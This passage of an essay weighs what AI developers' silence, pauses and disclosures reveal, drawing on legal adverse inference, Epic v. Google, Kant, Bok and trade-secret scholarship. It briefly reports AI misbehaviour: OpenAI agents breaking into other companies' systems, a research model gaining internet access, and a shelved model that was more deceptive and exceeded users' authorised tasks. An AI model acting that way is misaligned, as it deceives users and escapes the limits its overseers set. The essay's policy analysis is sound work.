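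The same fact can be a warning and a selling point. Amodei said that AI's growing role in building AI could outrun human control. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic makes that process the core of its business plan and predicts that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. These statements are good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research, but they don't show whether the company can control the result.

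### Pauses, a shelved model and lost customers

A company that gives up business bears the loss immediately, whether or not anyone believes its reasons. OpenAI has done this several times in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold after that, while smaller ones continued. A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it dealt with the problem.

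These pauses were probably expensive, since idle computers cost money and rivals kept working. But OpenAI would have had reason to stop even if it thought the idea of human extinction was absurd. Its agents had already broken into other companies' systems, and another attack could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers. So the pauses show that OpenAI believed its models could do serious damage soon, a risk the July attack had made hard to deny, but they are much weaker evidence that it fears a global catastrophe.

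Publicity may have made the August pause less of a sacrifice for OpenAI, which needed to look careful after an embarrassing incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic said it was carrying on because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had forced OpenAI to pause. A company could say that because its models really were safer or because it didn't want to lose time, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

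The shelved model is more informative about danger. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, an OpenAI safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

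In this case, outsiders learned roughly what the tests had found, which was bad news about a particular model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because businesses don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. Holding it back probably cost OpenAI less than the full value of the lost sales, especially as the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision is good evidence that the model misbehaved, and weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that pleased its customers but worried its safety staff.

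Anthropic's clearest loss of business came from a dispute about misuse. The company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that the dispute could make other customers delay or abandon purchases. The refusal shows that Anthropic would risk government business over how people use AI, but a company could do that without worrying about losing control of its models.

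The companies have also begun to share some commercially sensitive figures. In November OpenAI published the record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text before the later stages of training. In December *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that each developer promise not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. Each company gave up a little secrecy by publishing its record. Stopping at a limit while a rival went past it would be a far greater sacrifice, and much better evidence that the company believed its own warnings.

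Employees who resign from an AI company in protest may also give up a fortune. The New Republic cites a report that more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares worth $6.6 billion, or about $11 million each on average. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose shares worth millions of dollars to remain free to criticise it, though the company later let him keep them. His choice is strong evidence that he was sincere and wasn't trying to promote OpenAI, though he could still have been wrong about AI.

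## When may the public assume the worst of a silent company?

Outsiders often can't tell what a company knows from its silence, its spending or its warnings. Courts have a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit loses or withholds evidence, but they still have to reach a verdict. In some cases the judge lets the jury presume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the side responsible, which lawyers call an adverse inference.

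A famous early example is the English case Armory v Delamirie (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were the finest that would fit, unless the goldsmith produced them.

The stones were probably not that good, since few stones are. In the unravelling argument, buyers assume the worst of a silent seller because they infer that a better seller would speak up. The 1722 rule also keeps a wrongdoer from profiting by hiding evidence, so it can be fair even when it gives a poor estimate of what was hidden.

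American federal courts apply a stricter rule to lost emails, messages and other electronic records. A judge asks whether the party that lost them should have kept them because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the other side can get the information elsewhere. Even if the party failed in its duty and the information can't be replaced, the judge may let the jury presume that the records were unfavorable to the party only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

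The committee that revised this rule in 2015 explained in a note, reproduced by Utah Courts (2017), why carelessness isn't enough to infer that lost evidence was unfavorable. Even gross negligence "does not logically support that inference", because a careless party may lose evidence that would have helped it. If careless people lose good and bad records equally often, a loss doesn't change the odds that the missing records were bad. Deliberate destruction raises those odds, because people who destroy records on purpose mostly destroy the bad ones.

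### The deleted chats in Epic v. Google

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of app sales on Android phones. Google then had a duty to keep relevant evidence. But its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting, and Google left that choice to them.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Google’s Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024) describes evidence of how Google employees handled their messages. One employee, who worked on Google's deals with phone makers, asked colleagues to turn off chat history so that there would be no "trail of us talking about waivers". She testified that she had "no idea" which messages were relevant. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as legally privileged just to show that they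 were confidential. Other employees copied lawyers into emails for a similar purpose, a practice one of Google's lawyers called "fake privilege".

Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes the company's defence. Google said it had taken reasonable steps and that the missing chats did no harm because it had handed over a huge number of contracts, emails and other documents.

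The judge, James Donato, found that Google had willfully failed to keep the chats. He considered requiring the jury to presume the worst, but decided only to allow it. The court's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) told jurors they "may infer" that the deleted messages contained evidence unfavourable to Google. In December 2023 all nine jurors sided with Epic. According to MLex's *Google's failure to preserve internal chats 'concerning'*, a juror was troubled by the missing messages.

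It's hard to know how much the inference affected the verdict. The jurors also heard 45 witnesses and saw more than 300 documents, including one in which Google employees discussed using revenue deals to keep Amazon's app store off new phones. The inference also covered only deleted messages in a dispute about competition, so it would not justify assuming that Google's other secrets concern illegal conduct, let alone dangerous products.

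### When an AI developer has a duty to answer

Most silence by AI developers would not meet the court's conditions. A developer that doesn't answer a transparency index's question usually hasn't broken any duty. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, it deliberately withheld evidence, but under terms that allowed it to. A developer may deserve blame for never running a test, but it hasn't withheld a result.

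A secret can justify a harsher presumption in court than in public. OpenAI publishes little about its training data, and outsiders can't fairly treat that as an admission of wrongdoing. But OpenAI must hand over relevant evidence in the copyright case that the New York Times and other news organisations have brought against it. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July the news organisations accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" about how it trained ChatGPT. A presumption against OpenAI would be fair if a judge found that it had done this deliberately, but the accusation alone isn't enough to justify one.

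Safety laws create similar duties. If a large developer releases a new frontier model without the report that California's SB 53 requires, the public can reasonably treat the model as lacking an adequate risk assessment until the developer produces one. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the model is dangerous. Drug regulators likewise don't have to show that an untested medicine is harmful before refusing to approve it, because the law requires the manufacturer to show that it is safe.

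Even weak evidence can justify a modest response. In an earlier invented example, a company's silence raised the probability that its product was dangerous from 10% to 14%. Suppose that a dangerous product would cause a $100 million accident, which a $12 million inspection would prevent. The inspection is worth the money if the probability is above 12%, so the company's silence would be enough to justify it. Banning the product would sacrifice $50 million in benefits, so a ban would make sense only if the probability were above 50%.

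### Does a company with nothing to hide have nothing to fear?

People who want to draw stronger conclusions from a company's silence may argue that if you have nothing to hide, you have nothing to fear. Solove (2007), in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, examines how people use this argument to defend government surveillance. They claim that surveillance threatens privacy only if it uncovers illegal activity, which nobody has a right to keep private. Solove wrote the essay after he and several colleagues agreed that nobody had found a reply that would persuade the general public.

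Solove replied that the argument rests on a mistaken view of privacy as a way to conceal wrongdoing. Harmless facts can be revealing when combined. In a later essay, he gave the example of someone who buys a book about cancer and then a wig. Neither purchase is shameful, but a stranger who saw both could guess that the buyer was having chemotherapy. Solove also compared government databases to Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials use information about a man that he can't see or challenge.

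Much of this doesn't carry over to companies. A company has no illness to conceal and can't feel humiliated, and American law reflects the difference. Since 1906 the Supreme Court has denied corporations the right to withhold documents because they might be self-incriminating. The US Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rejects Argument that Corporations Have "Personal Privacy" Interests* (2011) describes a later case in which a group representing AT&T's competitors asked for records of a federal investigation into the company. AT&T objected, but the court ruled unanimously that a corporation has no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act.

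The balance of power is also different. A developer that knows how its model can fail, while the people at risk don't, is in the position of the officials in Kafka's *The Trial* rather than the defendant, who is never told the charge against him.

But a company that has done nothing shameful can still have reasons to keep information private. Rivals can learn from harmless facts, such as how much electricity its data centres use. Its files also contain people's personal information. ChatGPT's logs hold users' private conversations, so publishing them would expose the users as well as OpenAI.

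The saying is therefore false for companies too. But companies keep secrets mostly for commercial reasons, and the fear of losing money to a rival is a weaker excuse than a person's claim to a private life, especially when the secret concerns a danger to others.

### Kant's test and Bok's presumption

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. For example, a ruler who plans to break treaties whenever it is convenient can't admit this, because no other state would then trust him.

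The cigarette makers fail the test because they could not have announced their plan to cast doubt on evidence they privately accepted. The plan depended on people believing them. A soft drink company with a secret recipe passes, since it can openly say that it keeps the recipe secret.

It is often unclear, though, which principle to test. In 1940 American physicists could not have announced that they were withholding papers on nuclear fission without alerting their enemies to its importance. But they could have announced a general policy of withholding research that might help an enemy build weapons, so they pass Kant's test only if their policy is described broadly. An AI developer could make almost any secret pass by describing its policy broadly enough.

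Kant recognised another limit of the test. Passing it doesn't make an action right, because someone with enough power can announce an unjust plan without fearing resistance. A developer that tells investors its technology might cause human extinction is being open about the risk, but people who never agreed to bear that risk can still object.

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok regarded secrecy as morally neutral in itself, unlike lying, which always needs a justification. People are entitled to some control over what others know about them, but Bok did not think groups automatically have the same right. She argued that secrecy needs more justification when the people keeping the secret have power over others. She accepted some trade secrecy, but thought the usual defences of it, such as property rights and the need to reward invention, were weak when a secret concealed a risk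 to workers or the public.

The most serious objection to Bok's approach is that somebody has to see a secret to judge whether it conceals a risk. A developer can say that a withheld document describes only its training methods, and outsiders can't check. If they demand that it publish the document as proof, an honest developer has to give up its secret to defend itself. Bok's approach therefore works best when a company can show the document to someone in confidence.

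### The case for publishing secrets about risk

Some legal scholars think companies get far too much protection for their secrets. *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (Kapczynski, 2022) collects examples of what companies have called trade secrets or confidential business information. IBM, Apple, Google and Microsoft used these labels to protect figures on the diversity of their staff. Airbag makers tried and failed to use them to protect information about how their airbags performed, as distinct from how they were made. Fracking companies have used them to hide the identity of chemicals that can contaminate groundwater.

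Kapczynski argues that governments can make disclosure a condition of selling a product whenever the information helps explain what the product is. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1919, when it let Kansas require a company to print the percentage of each ingredient on its syrup labels. A company could keep its secret by staying out of the market. Courts have since become more protective of companies. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of cigarette brands, ruling that this would take the manufacturers' property without compensation.

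Regulators already hold many such secrets. Morten (2023) argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* that most major American regulators can legally publish at least some of them, although officials and scholars often assume otherwise. One exception is the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress has barred from disclosing trade secrets.

Morten's best example is from 1941, when federal inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Winthrop falsely told the FDA that only one batch was affected and customers that the tablets had a less serious fault. The FDA announced the contamination and published details of the manufacturing process. Winthrop had put the machines for two drugs side by side, which made it easy for workers to mix them up. The scandal led the agency to introduce manufacturing controls for the whole industry.

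A bare warning would have been enough to stop patients from taking the tablets, but other manufacturers needed the details to avoid the same mistake. Cotra makes a similar argument about AI. Cotra thinks it is too early to have outside evaluators verify developers' safety claims, as many people want, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and no developer's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Good results on an alignment test, for example, may mean only that a developer has trained its model to do well on that test.

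If an evaluator then announced that the risk was acceptable, readers would have a second opaque judgment but still no evidence to base a safety standard on. Cotra accepts that readers must generally trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw. She doesn't think readers should also have to trust the evaluators' interpretation, since other scientists may reasonably disagree with it.

If Cotra is right, assuming the worst of a silent developer is a poor substitute for making it publish evidence. The assumption might justify holding back a model, but engineers could not use it to learn which safeguards work.

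### When openness adds to the danger

The details of Winthrop's factory were of little use to a poisoner, but some evidence about AI, such as a model's instructions for making a virus, could help someone cause harm if it were published.

Nick Bostrom studied a less direct danger in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness about research and code to be mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve the technology, but he feared that in the long term it would intensify the race to build AI that surpasses humans. If openness cut the leading developer's advantage from six months to one, for example, the developer could spend at most one month, instead of six, making its system safer without losing first place.

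Bostrom also saw a benefit in a closer race, since a small group would find it harder to keep the gains from AI for itself. He favoured partial openness, which would let outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

This position is closer to Cotra's than it may seem, because both would let outsiders work on safety. But safety research can be hard to separate from other AI research. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also helped make chatbots a commercial success. A developer that published such a method would help its rivals build better products as well as safer ones.

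The usual argument for trade secrets applies to AI companies too. If rivals could copy every discovery at once, companies would have less reason to pay for research, including safety research. This is a good reason to protect a company's methods, but a weaker reason to hide its test results.

A developer that withholds something as an information hazard has a conflict of interest, since the same secrecy may protect its lead over competitors. Its decision is easier to defend if the secrecy is temporary. People who find a software flaw, for example, often give the manufacturer 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. A developer could similarly say when it will release a redacted passage, or what would have to happen first.

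### Showing a secret to a few people

Courts often let only the other side's lawyers and experts see a company's trade secrets. Morten proposes that regulators do something similar by keeping companies' secrets in what he calls "gardens". Regulators could admit researchers who agreed to use the information only for approved purposes, and keep competitors out.

Private disclosure suits information that would be dangerous to publish but somebody needs to act on. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argues that when a developer discovers that its model can explain new ways to make biological weapons, it must immediately tell government officials and biosecurity experts. They could then start preparing defences without the public seeing the instructions.

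Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a useful principle from accounting for deciding who needs what information. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decision. A legislator deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know that it can help make a weapon, but not how. A scientist checking the test behind that finding needs more detail, and might have to read it under supervision.

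A regulator that receives confidential disclosures may become as secretive as the company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed hundreds of people in 2018 and 2019, the passengers' group Flyers Rights asked the Federal Aviation Administration for the technical documents behind its decision to let the plane fly again. The agency withheld details of the flight control system. Flyers Rights argued that independent experts couldn't evaluate the decision without them, but it lost in court and again on appeal in 2023. Outside evaluators may have less power than a regulator, and often have to accept an AI developer's answers on trust.

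An offer of confidential review makes a company's silence easier to interpret. The company can't justify refusing by saying that publication would help rivals or criminals, although it may still fear a leak. Suppose that 60% of companies with a dangerous product would refuse such a review, compared with 15% of companies with a safe one. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the probability of danger from 10% to about 31%. If the law also required the review, a company that refused would be breaking a duty, as Google did with its chats, and a regulator could fairly keep the product off the market until the company complied.
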